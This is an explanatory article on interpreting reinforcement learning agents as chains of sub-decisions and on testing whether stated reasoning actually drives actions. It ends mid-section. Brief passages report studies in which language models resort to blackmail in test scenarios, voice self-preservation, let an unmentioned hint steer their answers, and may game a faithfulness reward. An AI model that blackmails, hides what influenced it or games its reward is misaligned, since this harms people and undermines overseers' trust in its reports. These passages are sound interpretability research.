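# Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Choices as Sequences of Sub-Decisions

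## What a sub-decision is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In most current agents, a neural network computes the action directly from what the agent observes, with nothing in between that a person can read. Decision decomposition tries to fill that gap by describing a single choice of action as a sequence of sub-decisions that ends in the action. Each sub-decision is a smaller choice or judgement that a person can read.

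A sub-decision can be a test of the situation (is the enemy in range?), a subgoal, a named concept, one component of the action or a sentence of reasoning. It has to come before the action and help determine it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a system can output a sensible list of steps but compute its action without using them.

### A small agent and its vocabulary

In an invented game, the agent commands one unit on a board with two enemies, A and B. Each turn it must pick an action type (attack or move) and a target (A or B), which gives four possible actions: attack A, attack B, move towards A, and move towards B.

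The state is the full situation at one moment, here the position and health of all three units. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. If fog hides B's health, the state includes B's health but the observation does not. (When the agent sees everything, the two are the same, and many authors then write "state" for both.) After each action, the environment returns a single number called the reward, such as +1 when an enemy falls, −1 when the agent's own unit falls, and 0 otherwise. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid o)$ to each action $a$ given the observation $o$.

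An agent that cared only about the next reward would never walk towards a distant enemy. What it learns to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks a reward for every turn of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving towards B now and destroying it next turn gives a return of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, if the game stops there. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values for the best possible policy and corrects its estimate after every turn:

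$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for moving towards B is 0.5, the move brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the new estimate is $0.5 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.54$. Millions of such corrections can produce a very good player without requiring the agent to form or store reasons for its moves.

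### What one forward pass exposes

Suppose the trained network gives attack A a probability of 0.62, attack B 0.08, move towards A 0.05 and move towards B 0.25. It computes these numbers in one forward pass, a single run of arithmetic from input to output. Anyone who has the network can print the intermediate results, but they are not labelled.

There are also many of these numbers, even in a small game. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The board is only 8 by 8 squares. Each of the network's three layers of memory cells holds 32 numbers per square, and the network updates them all three times before every move. It therefore holds 6,144 numbers at any instant and computes about 18,000 to choose between a few directions.

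The output is only slightly more helpful. A probability of 0.62 for attacking A fits an agent that finishes off weakened enemies, one that attacks the greater threat, and one that attacks whatever stands on the left. These agents would choose differently on the next board. One common remedy is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the action and might single out A's health. But *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, points out that knowing the influential features does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Feature attribution would highlight A's health whether the agent was attacking A to remove a danger or to clear a path to B.

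### The general form

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a general formula for agents that produce intermediate steps. They wrote it for driving agents that reason in words before they steer, but nothing in it depends on driving or on words. With sub-decisions $z_1$ to $z_K$, action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$\pi(a, z_1, \dots, z_K \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z_1, \dots, z_K, o)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(z_k \mid z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, o)$$

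The agent chooses $z_1$ based on the observation, then $z_2$ based on the observation and $z_1$, and so on. Finally, it chooses the action based on the observation and all the sub-decisions. The probability of the whole sequence, including the action, is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Suppose the game agent works this way, where $z_1$ is its judgement about which enemy is weaker and $z_2$ is the action type. It judges A weaker with probability 0.7. If it does, it chooses to attack with probability 0.9, and if it then chooses to attack, it attacks A with probability 0.95. This route has probability $0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.60$. If the agent attacks A with probability 0.62 overall, the remaining 0.02 comes from other routes, such as judging B weaker and attacking A anyway. Adding the probabilities of every route that ends in a given action recovers that action's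 probability under the ordinary policy. The agent can therefore reach the same action by different routes, and a decomposition reports which one it took this time.

The driving system of Foutter and colleagues describes the scene, justifies the manoeuvre, and then makes a coarse decision about speed (yield, follow the vehicle ahead) and direction (keep the lane, turn right). After these three stages, it produces the action, which is a list of points for the car to drive through. When a fallen tree blocks the lane, the trace might record that the adjacent lane is clear and a dashed line permits crossing, and the decision would be to change lanes.

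The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any system that outputs some $z$'s and an action. The observation appears in every factor, including the last, which leaves room for a bypass, a path by which the observation influences the action without passing through the sub-decisions. In the extreme case, $\pi(a \mid z_1, \dots, z_K, o)$ equals $\pi(a \mid o)$, and the sub-decisions have no effect on the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, describes such designs, which compute a reasoning text and a trajectory from shared visual features, with no explicit dependence of the trajectory on the text. They are built this way for speed, because long verbal reasoning takes too much time for a moving car.

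A stricter version closes the gap by letting each step depend only on the one before it:

$$\pi(a, z_1, \dots, z_K \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\; p(a \mid z_K)$$

In this stricter form, only the first sub-decision uses the observation, and the action depends only on the last sub-decision. This is demanding because each step must pass on everything that later steps need. The game agent described above doesn't meet this requirement, since its second sub-decision, "attack", does not name a target. It would have to be "attack A". Most practical systems keep the looser form, so their faithfulness (the degree to which the stated sub-decisions determine the action) must be established by intervention, which means overwriting a sub-decision and checking whether the action changes.

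Even when a sub-decision does determine the action, it can be unclear how the agent made that sub-decision, because each factor in the formula may itself be a neural network. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) addresses this problem in agents that first select a skill, a lower-level policy that then runs for several steps. An observer can tell which skill is active but not how the agent selected it. The paper replaces the learned selector with readable if-then rules whose conditions never overlap, so at most one rule applies in any state. The skills remain neural networks.

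### Where the sub-decisions come from

Some agents are built to decide in steps. Their training requires them to make an intermediate choice, which is recorded in some form before they act. For example, a game agent might have one output that picks the action type and a second that receives the type and picks the target. The designer determines in advance what each step decides, and the agent learns what to choose at each one.

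Other sub-decisions come from a surrogate, a simpler model that researchers train to imitate a finished policy and then examine in its place. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests on the state. In one of its environments, a search-and-rescue task, a medic heals victims and an engineer clears rubble. For an agent that explores, the path through the tree mostly tests whether rooms remain unexplored, while for one that removes rubble as it finds it, the path tests for rubble. From the first path, the paper infers that the agent is currently interested in exploration and is ignoring rubble it can see. This is a fair guess about the behaviour, but the tests belong to the tree, and the original network may contain nothing like them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey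 of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the reader sees the approximation and not the original policy. Fidelity, the share of states in which both pick the same action, measures how well the surrogate imitates the policy, but it cannot remove that limitation.

A network can also form sub-decisions without being designed to. Bush and colleagues trained small linear classifiers, called probes, on the internal numbers of their Sokoban agent. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network already contained the information in a simple form. Together, the predictions traced paths from boxes to targets, which amounted to a plan. The researchers could also steer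 the agent by altering this plan inside the network. That is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the plan than the probes alone provide, since a network may hold information it never uses.

Surveys of the field usually divide explanations into intrinsic ones, where the policy is readable as it stands, and post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. Decoded plans do not fit neatly into either category. They are produced after training, like a surrogate, but they concern the original network's own computation. For the question of what produces the action, whether an explanation concerns the original network matters more than when it was produced.

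### Steps and reasons

A different line of work splits the reward instead of the decision. The designer separates the reward into named parts, such as damage dealt and safety, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. If attacking A has a high Q-value for damage and a low one for safety, while moving towards B has the opposite, a person can see why the agent preferred one to the other. The parts give reasons for the choice but are not steps towards it, because they have no order and the agent still picks the action with the highest total Q-value in a single step.

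Methods that split a decision into a sequence of sub-decisions and methods that split its value into parts often use the same terms, and one well-known method does both. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich breaks a task into subtasks that call one another like subroutines in a program, and these calls form a sequence of sub-decisions. He also writes the value of the whole task as a sum of the subtasks' values, which shows what each subtask is worth.

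"Decision decomposition" is not a settled technical term, and similar phrases mean different things. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) splits the expected future after an action into one predicted outcome per time step. This shows when consequences should arrive, but not how the agent chose the action. "Action decomposition" in *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (2021) is much closer to splitting the choice itself. Several small agents each pick a branch in a tree of options, and their choices combine into one action out of possibly millions. The purpose was to make this huge set of actions manageable.

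### Methods with an older purpose

Hierarchies like this are typically meant to speed up learning. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a system in which high-level managers learn to set tasks for sub-managers, which learn to carry them out. The tasks need not have a built-in meaning, because the sub-managers learn what earns reward while each task is in force. In a simple maze, this system explored more efficiently than a learner without levels. Dietterich also tested how fast MAXQ learned. In MAXQ the programmer supplies the subtasks, and Dietterich warned that a badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best policy.

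*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) argues for hierarchy mainly as an aid to learning, because it helps an agent explore, identify which choices led to a reward, and reuse skills in new tasks. It describes interpretability as a benefit "of a different character" that not every hierarchical algorithm provides. When an algorithm does provide it, an observer can follow a robot's behaviour as steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" instead of as forces at its joints.

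A method designed for another purpose is sometimes interpreted as an explanation afterward. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (2024) proposes a way to learn from less experience, then interprets each action as an attempt to complete the subtask the higher level has selected. It also searches a tree of previously achieved subtasks for the agent's future plan, and leaves the plan uninterpreted if the search finds nothing within a set depth. The interpretation of the current action is accurate only to the extent that the lower level would act differently under another subtask. Aiming for faster learning does not guarantee that it would, or that a useful subtask will be one a person can name.

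### Among other ways of explaining agents

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them. He groups methods by what they explain (a whole policy, one run of interaction, or a single action) and how they explain it. Most of the methods relevant here are interpretable policies, the largest group among those that explain a policy, with 88 works. Of these, 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a surrogate, most often a decision tree. Hierarchical policies account for 20 of the 54, and only 12 of the 20 focus on interpretability. He classes them as explaining the policy because the explanation of any single action follows from the policy's readable form. He places reward decomposition among methods that explain one action. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025)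 similarly separates splitting the value function from giving the policy a readable structure.

Baier and colleagues divide the field by what is being explained: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm that makes or learns the decisions, and the environment. They define a sequence as actions over time, each affected by earlier actions and by expected consequences. The sub-decisions in the formula above all lie within one such action, except that a skill, once selected, may govern many turns. An explanation can work for a single action but not for the whole sequence, or the reverse. For example, "A is weaker, so attack, so attack A" explains one turn but not the agent's strategy for winning.

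The survey by Saulières includes papers only up to 2024, so it omits the decoded Sokoban plans, published in 2025, and the 2026 work of Foutter and colleagues on driving agents. In the driving work, the sub-decisions are sentences, and it is easy to produce a plausible sentence.

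## How to test whether a sub-decision produces the action

Researchers test an agent's sub-decisions in four main ways: comparing total reward, comparing chosen actions, checking whether the stated steps agree with the action, and overwriting a step to measure how the action changes. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, and only overwriting a step can show that the action depends on it.

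### Equal return and fidelity

An agent with readable steps is good enough to replace an opaque one if it earns the same return, but the two may still make different choices. In the two-enemy game, both could earn a total reward of +2 even if one destroys A first and the other destroys B first.

Fidelity compares the moves themselves. For a surrogate $\hat\pi$, an original policy $\pi$ and a sample of $N$ states, it is

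$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the policy picks in state $s_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the policy and the surrogate pick the same action and 0 otherwise. Fidelity depends on which states are sampled. A surrogate can score 0.95 on ordinary play and still pick the wrong action whenever the agent's unit is close to death, if such states make up no more than 5% of the sample. Even a fidelity of 1 doesn't establish why the agent chose its actions, because several different rules can fit the same choices, as with the single attack on A.

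### Agreement between the steps and the action

Behavioural faithfulness means that an agent's stated steps are consistent with the observation, with one another and with the action. A reader can assess it from a record of what the agent observed, stated and did. Foutter and colleagues turn it into a score by checking pairs $(u,v)$, where $u$ comes before $v$:

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v)$$

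In this formula, $\tau$ is the record of one decision, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of pairs, and $R(u,v)$ is 1 if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 otherwise. A single inconsistent pair makes the whole score 0. They check the four links from their driving agent's camera image to its trajectory. They also compare the trajectory directly with the written justification, to catch a trajectory that fits the coarse decision but not the reasons behind it.

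### What mechanistic faithfulness requires

Mechanistic faithfulness concerns what the agent would do if a step were different. Foutter and colleagues define it for the strict chain, $o \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to a$. For every step $k$ and every alternative value $z_k'$, they require that

$$p\bigl(a \mid o, z_1,\dots,z_{k-1};\ do(z_k=z_k')\bigr) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} p(z_{k+1}\mid z_k')\cdots p(z_K\mid z_{K-1})\,p(a\mid z_K)$$

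The notation $do(z_k = z_k')$ comes from causal inference and means that someone sets step $k$ to $z_k'$ by hand. The left side is the probability of the action after this intervention. The right side is the predicted probability, found by adding up the probabilities of every route from the new value through the later steps to the action. (If step $k$ is the last one, the right side is $p(a\mid z_K')$.) The observation $o$ and the earlier steps appear only on the left, so the two sides match only if what the agent saw or stated earlier has no further effect on the action's probability once the new value is set.

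Suppose the game agent first judges which enemy is weaker and then gives itself a full order. After "B is weaker", it chooses "attack B" with probability 0.9 and "move towards B" with probability 0.1. It carries out an order to attack with probability 0.95, and never attacks after an order to move. An experimenter takes a board where the agent has judged A weaker and overwrites that judgement with "B is weaker". The agent should now attack B with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. If it attacks B with probability 0.30 and mostly keeps attacking A, the observation is affecting the action through a bypass that skips the judgement. One such mismatch refutes mechanistic faithfulness, but a match supports it only for the values the experimenter tried.

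Similarly, *CASE* (2026) requires that an instruction to a language model influence the answer only through the written reasoning. This is hard to enforce because the model answers using its internal states for the reasoning text, which it computed with access to the instruction. Even if the instruction is hidden just before the model answers, it may still influence the answer through those states.

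### Why consistency is necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, a mechanistically faithful agent always produces consistent records, or $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{F}(\tau)] = 1$. They argue that each step in such an agent comes only from the step before it, so neighbouring steps must be consistent. When steps are further apart, the earlier one influences the later one only through the steps between them. Every checked pair therefore scores 1, as does the product of the scores, so an inconsistent record means the agent is unfaithful.

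The argument relies on the steps having their ordinary meaning. For example, an agent could move right whenever it states "left". It would have no bypass, and overwriting its statement would change the action as the definition requires, but its statements would contradict its actions.

An agent's sub-decisions can agree with its action without producing it. The agent can compute the action directly from the observation and separately generate sub-decisions that suit the same observation. Because both depend on that observation, they agree and pass every consistency check, even though the sub-decisions have no effect on the action.

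### A worked example

An agent at a fork must go left or right. The observation favours right, the agent states "right", and it moves right with probability 0.98. When an experimenter changes the statement to "left" but leaves the observation unchanged, the agent still moves right with probability 0.90. Changing the statement therefore lowers the probability of moving right by only $0.98 - 0.90 = 0.08$, although statement and action agree 98% of the time without the change.

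Suppose the agent behaves symmetrically when the observation favours left. Its probabilities of moving right are then:

| | Statement is "right" | Statement is "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Observation favours right | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Observation favours left | 0.10 | 0.02 |

If the agent always states the favoured direction, ordinary play produces only the 0.98 and 0.02 cases, a difference of 0.96 in the probability of moving right. Causal mediation analysis divides this total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through an intermediate step, here the statement. With the statement held at "left", changing the observation raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90, a direct effect of 0.88. Changing the statement as well adds the remaining 0.08, so only a twelfth of the observation's effect passes through the statement. In a mechanistically faithful agent, the two rows of the table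 would be identical.

No amount of ordinary play would reveal this. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish three properties of written reasoning, which also apply to other sub-decisions. Sufficiency means that the steps are enough to predict the action, completeness means that the observation adds nothing to that prediction, and necessity means that changing the steps changes the action. At the fork, the agent's statement is sufficient because it predicts the action almost perfectly, and complete because the observation always matches it and so adds nothing. But the statement largely lacks necessity, and Jia and colleagues stress that testing for necessity requires an intervention.

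Mediation analysis can also reveal influences that the steps do not mention. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses it to measure how much of a hint's effect on a language model's answer passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied the same question with 40 multiple-choice problems and hints such as a professor's supposed opinion. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, copied longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers for each portion. The hinted answer generally became more common as the copied portion grew, so the reasoning helped to produce the answer even though it did not disclose the hint's influence.

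### How often agreement hides a bypass

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between agreement and dependence in twelve language models. Before answering, each model had to write an intermediate structure, such as a completed grading rubric or a trace of a program's variables. The researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer, so every edit to the structure implies exactly one new answer.

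On a fact-checking task, the models' answers matched their own intermediate structure in 72% of cases on average, but matched both the original and the edited structure in only 49%. Some of that drop would occur even if the models were just erratic, because two matches are less likely than one. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, are clearer. When it predicted a program's output, its answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases but the edited trace in only 17%. When it graded chemistry answers, the match rate was 83% both before and after editing.

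This is probably because the output can be worked out from the program and its input alone, whereas the grade has to be added up from the rubric. The same problem may arise in reinforcement learning, where the observation is often enough to choose the action. It can persist even when the intermediate step improves performance. On a task about tables, writing a query first raised average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.49, but answers matched the query both before and after editing in only about 22% of cases.

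A model might also fail to use an edited step because the final calculation is hard for it. When Somov and colleagues gave that calculation to an external tool, most of the problem disappeared. The tool receives only what the model passes to it, so the improvement could have occurred because the model no longer had to do the arithmetic, because it could no longer bypass the edited step, or both.

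### Inputs the agent never met

An intervention can create a situation that never arose in training. If the agent at the fork always states the favoured direction, it has never had to act on "left" while the observation favoured right, so training did not determine what it does in that case. The 0.90 shows that the observation can override the statement, but it may partly reflect how the network responds to a contradiction that was absent from training.

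The same problem affects interventions on a network's internal numbers. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate it with states that lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its center. They found that three common methods also push real networks into unnatural states. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if the unusual state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave idle. That pathway can produce the expected action and so seem to confirm a false explanation.

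One remedy is to use replacements the agent could plausibly have produced itself. Macar and colleagues compared such replacements with less natural ones in test scenarios where language models could resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other contexts, had little effect. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. An experimenter who used only handwritten sentences would have underestimated the reasoning's influence.

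Removing steps can lead to the opposite error, which is overestimating how much their content matters. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that must decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. Without any reasoning, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format. After controlling for this, Mendi and Bent found that the content had a modest but reliable effect.

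The result also depends on whether the test changes the written text or the model's internal numbers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small language models chains of lookups among invented words, then changed one stated step so that it implied a specific new answer. With the larger model, editing the text produced that answer in 88.2% of cases. Copying in the internal numbers from a run with the changed step produced it in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% when they copied the same numbers to a random place. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. However, copying the numbers for the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded only 83% of the time, so part of the gap may reflect the limits of copying.

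### When overwriting a step changes nothing

If overwriting a step doesn't change the action, the step may be irrelevant, or something else may produce the same action. Suppose the game agent states "A is weaker" and "A is closer", and either reason is enough to make it attack A. Overwriting only one leaves the other in place, so the agent still attacks A and each reason appears irrelevant when tested separately. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that standard interventions systematically miss such causes.

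Written reasoning often contains such backups. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing individual steps did not reveal distinct roles for them, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. Components inside a network can also act as backups. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), disabling one component makes later components adjust, so the behaviour partly survives. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by disabling the main components first and then looking for others that have become important.

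A model that reasons in words often repeats a deleted sentence later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea was absent from the whole text. In the blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and their complete absence made almost no difference to the decision. That is much better evidence of irrelevance than deleting a sentence once would give. However, removing several steps together takes the agent further from anything it encountered in training.

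Testing each link in a chain separately can also mislead. Mueller repeats a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, overwriting an agent's first step may change its second, and overwriting the second may change the action, even though overwriting the first leaves the action unchanged. An experimenter therefore needs to measure each step's effect on the final action.

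### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether common faithfulness metrics can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They edited language models to give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is edited so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another so that London is. Both deny that Paris is the capital, but the faithful explanation is different for each. A good metric should score a model's own explanation higher than the other model's.

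None of the measures beat the 50% baseline on all four tasks with both models tested. The most reliable measure, which paraphrases the reasoning, did significantly better than chance in five of eight comparisons. The edits did not always work, especially on an analogy task, so flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the poor scores.

Recording probabilities helped considerably in a test that cuts the reasoning short and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking questions, this measure favoured the right explanation in 3% of cases when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and in 75% when it recorded the change in probability. The 3% is so low partly because a tie counts as a failure. Similarly, if the agent at the fork always took its most probable action, it would go right under either statement, and a test that recorded only the action would miss the effect of 0.08.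 But recording probabilities is not always enough. In Mendi and Bent's experiments, the probability of the chosen action was close to 1 whether the reasoning was intact, corrupted or missing, so one such measure could not distinguish real reasoning from explanations added afterwards.

Training an agent to score well on a flawed test can also fail to improve its faithfulness. Mendi and Bent gave their model extra reward if a correct decision changed when its reasoning was cut short. The model's faithfulness did not measurably improve, possibly because it could earn the extra reward by making its decision depend on whether reasoning was present, without using the content of that reasoning.

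## Choosing the parts of an action one after another

In the two-enemy game, the action type and the target are sub-decisions that are also parts of the action itself. Overwriting "attack" with "move" always changes what the unit does, so a record of these steps can't be false in the way a written reason can. The record can still mislead readers about how the steps relate. They may take "attack, then A" to mean that the agent chose A as something to attack, when it may have picked the target without using the type.

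An autoregressive policy lets the later choice depend on the earlier one. It picks the parts of an action in a fixed order, and the probabilities for each part depend on the observation and on the parts already picked. This follows the general formula for a decomposition, except that the sub-decisions now make up the whole action. Each part has its own head, an output layer that gives a probability to every option for that part. A simpler design uses independent heads, which see the observation but not one another's choices. For an action with $D$ parts, the policy is then:

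$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_D \mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{D}\pi(a_i \mid o)$$

Researchers use both designs mainly to reduce the number of outputs. An action with three parts and ten options for each part has 1,000 combinations, but three heads, one for each part, need only 30 outputs in total.

### A function, then its arguments

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players gather resources and command many units in real time. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduces a learning environment for the game that treats each action as a function followed by its arguments. To move, for example, an agent specifies whether to queue the order and which point on the screen to move to. There are about 300 functions and 13 types of argument, so listing a probability for every complete action would take millions of values. The paper therefore proposes an autoregressive policy, which chooses the parts one after another, each conditioned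 on those already chosen. It notes that the parts could be chosen in any order, but that choosing the function before the screen position is natural because where to click depends on what the click is for.

The paper's baseline agents use independent heads instead. They mask unavailable functions by setting their probability to zero and rescaling the rest. A log of their play would still show "move, to this point", even though the choice of point did not depend on the choice to move.

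*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trains agents on recordings of human games. The agents pick seven arguments in order: the function, the delay before the next action, whether to queue the order, whether to repeat it, which units should act, which unit to target, and a point on the map. After each pick, the network turns the chosen value into a vector and uses it to compute the next pick. Choosing which units should act takes 64 separate picks.

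The steps of one action can have different origins, and the sequence does not show which origin each step has. All of these agents rely on a model that imitates the human players. Some then use the results of games to improve the choice of function and delay, but keep the imitation model for the other five arguments because that was simpler to implement. Such an agent may attack because attacking tends to win, and pick a certain enemy because people in the recordings tended to pick it.

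### What independent heads lose

Suppose that on one board the policy of the game agent is:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Move | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent attacks with probability 0.6 and picks target A with probability 0.7. Independent heads can match both probabilities, but they then attack A with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, attack B with 0.18, move towards A with 0.28 and move towards B with 0.12, even though the agent should never move towards B. No other setting of the heads solves the problem, because they can only rule out moving towards B by ruling out either all movement or every action aimed at B.

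This kind of mismatch is dangerous in some tasks. *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drugs that may be safe individually but harmful together.

However, independent heads work just as well when the agent always takes the same action in a given state. One head can output "move" and the other "A", each computed from the same observation, and the two will always be compatible. Independent heads are a disadvantage when the agent chooses at random between several combinations, as it does while exploring.

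This may be why some experiments found no benefit from conditioning. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested autoregressive policies on small StarCraft II tasks and found no significant improvement, although masking unavailable actions was crucial in one task. The paper suggests that autoregressive policies might help more with a larger set of actions.

In *Component-Action Deep Q-Learning for Real-Time Strategy Game AI* (Kelly, 2021), an agent fights StarCraft II battles using one head to pick the function and another to pick one of 7,056 screen positions. The best position is near an enemy if the function is to attack, but near the agent's own units if the function is to select them. Because the position head does not receive the chosen function, it has to learn, in effect, which function the other head will choose. Kelly tried giving it the function directly,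 but performance did not improve. Kelly suspects that a larger network and more training would be needed.

Two agents with the same score can look equally coordinated in ordinary play but differ in whether one step of an action affects the next. An experimenter could test for this by changing the chosen function from "select" to "attack" while leaving the observation unchanged. A position head that uses the chosen function can then shift its choice to an enemy. A head that infers the function from the observation will still point at the agent's own units, so the agent will attack the wrong place.

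Independent heads are still common. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to adjust several settings of a search algorithm at once. It assumes that the settings are independent given the state, and takes the most probable value of each. On the board above, this rule would choose "attack" and "A", which have a joint probability of 0.3, even though moving towards A has probability 0.4. The paper splits the action so that learning scales to many combinations, rather than to make the policy interpretable.

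### Masks that follow the earlier choice

An earlier choice can also affect a later one by ruling out options. In *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, Bamford and Ovalle (2021) arrange the possible actions in a tree, where each path from the root to a leaf specifies one complete action. In one of their examples, the agent first chooses to move, attack or use a food item, and the "move" and "attack" branches each divide into four directions. If the agent has no food and no enemy is nearby, the environment marks only the "move" branch as valid.

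At each step, the agent reads the mask stored at its current node. The mask adds a large negative number to the score of every invalid option, so those options have almost zero probability. The agent then picks one of the remaining options and moves to that node.

The mask needs to change with the earlier choice to rule out invalid combinations. Suppose an agent selects a box by picking its column and then its row, and the only boxes are at column 2, row 7 and column 5, row 3. A single mask for the rows has to allow both 7 and 3, so the agent can pick column 2 and row 3, where there is no box. A conditional mask leaves only row 7 once the agent has picked column 2.

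Bamford and Ovalle tested this in Clusters, a puzzle game in which the player pushes coloured boxes against fixed blocks of the same colour. They kept the rules the same and varied how the agent specifies its actions. In the two largest versions, where the agent selects a box by its coordinates, the full tree needed 27 and 30 outputs. A flatter, two-level tree needed 134 and 142 outputs and performed about the same. When they merged all the masks at each level into one, the agent did about as badly as without masking.

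In these trees, the earlier choice affects the later one only through the mask, which removes options but does not change the agent's preferences among those that remain. In the two-enemy game, both targets are valid for both action types, so the masks would remove nothing and the two choices would be independent. Bamford and Ovalle mention richer dependence between choices as future work.

A path through such a tree therefore depends on the rules of the game as well as the agent's preferences. When the mask leaves only one option, as with row 7, the path includes a step where the agent had no choice.

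### An action, then its objects

In *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2021), the later choice depends much more fully on the earlier one. The agent receives the situation as a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations, such as one block resting on another. A graph neural network computes a vector for each object by repeatedly passing information along the edges.

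The agent first picks a type of action, based on a summary of the whole graph, and then picks the objects one at a time. In BlockWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the action is move($x$, $y$), which puts block $x$ on top of $y$. After picking $x$, the network marks that block in the graph and passes information along the edges twice more. This updates the other objects' vectors to reflect the choice of $x$, and the agent uses them to pick $y$. Janisch and colleagues chose this design because choosing $y$ makes sense only once $x$ is known.

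The steps refer to objects rather than screen coordinates, so a person can read the steps directly, and the same network works for any number of objects. After training on problems with five blocks, the agent solved 78% of problems with 20 blocks.

Some actions have preconditions. For instance, the agent can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. If the agent picks a first object and then finds no valid second one, it rules out the first pick and chooses again. A record of only the completed action would not show the rejected choice.

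When an action applies to a whole set of objects, the same agent makes independent choices instead of sequential ones. In a task about keeping a computer network running, it computes a probability for each machine and decides separately whether to restart it. These decisions have no order to interpret, and selecting one machine does not affect whether another is selected.

### One policy in two orders

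A designer could let the agent pick the type first or the target first, and either order can reproduce the policy in the table above exactly.

If the agent chooses the type first, it attacks with probability 0.6 and moves with probability 0.4. After "attack" it picks each target with probability 0.5, and after "move" it always picks A. The probability of attacking A is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, as required.

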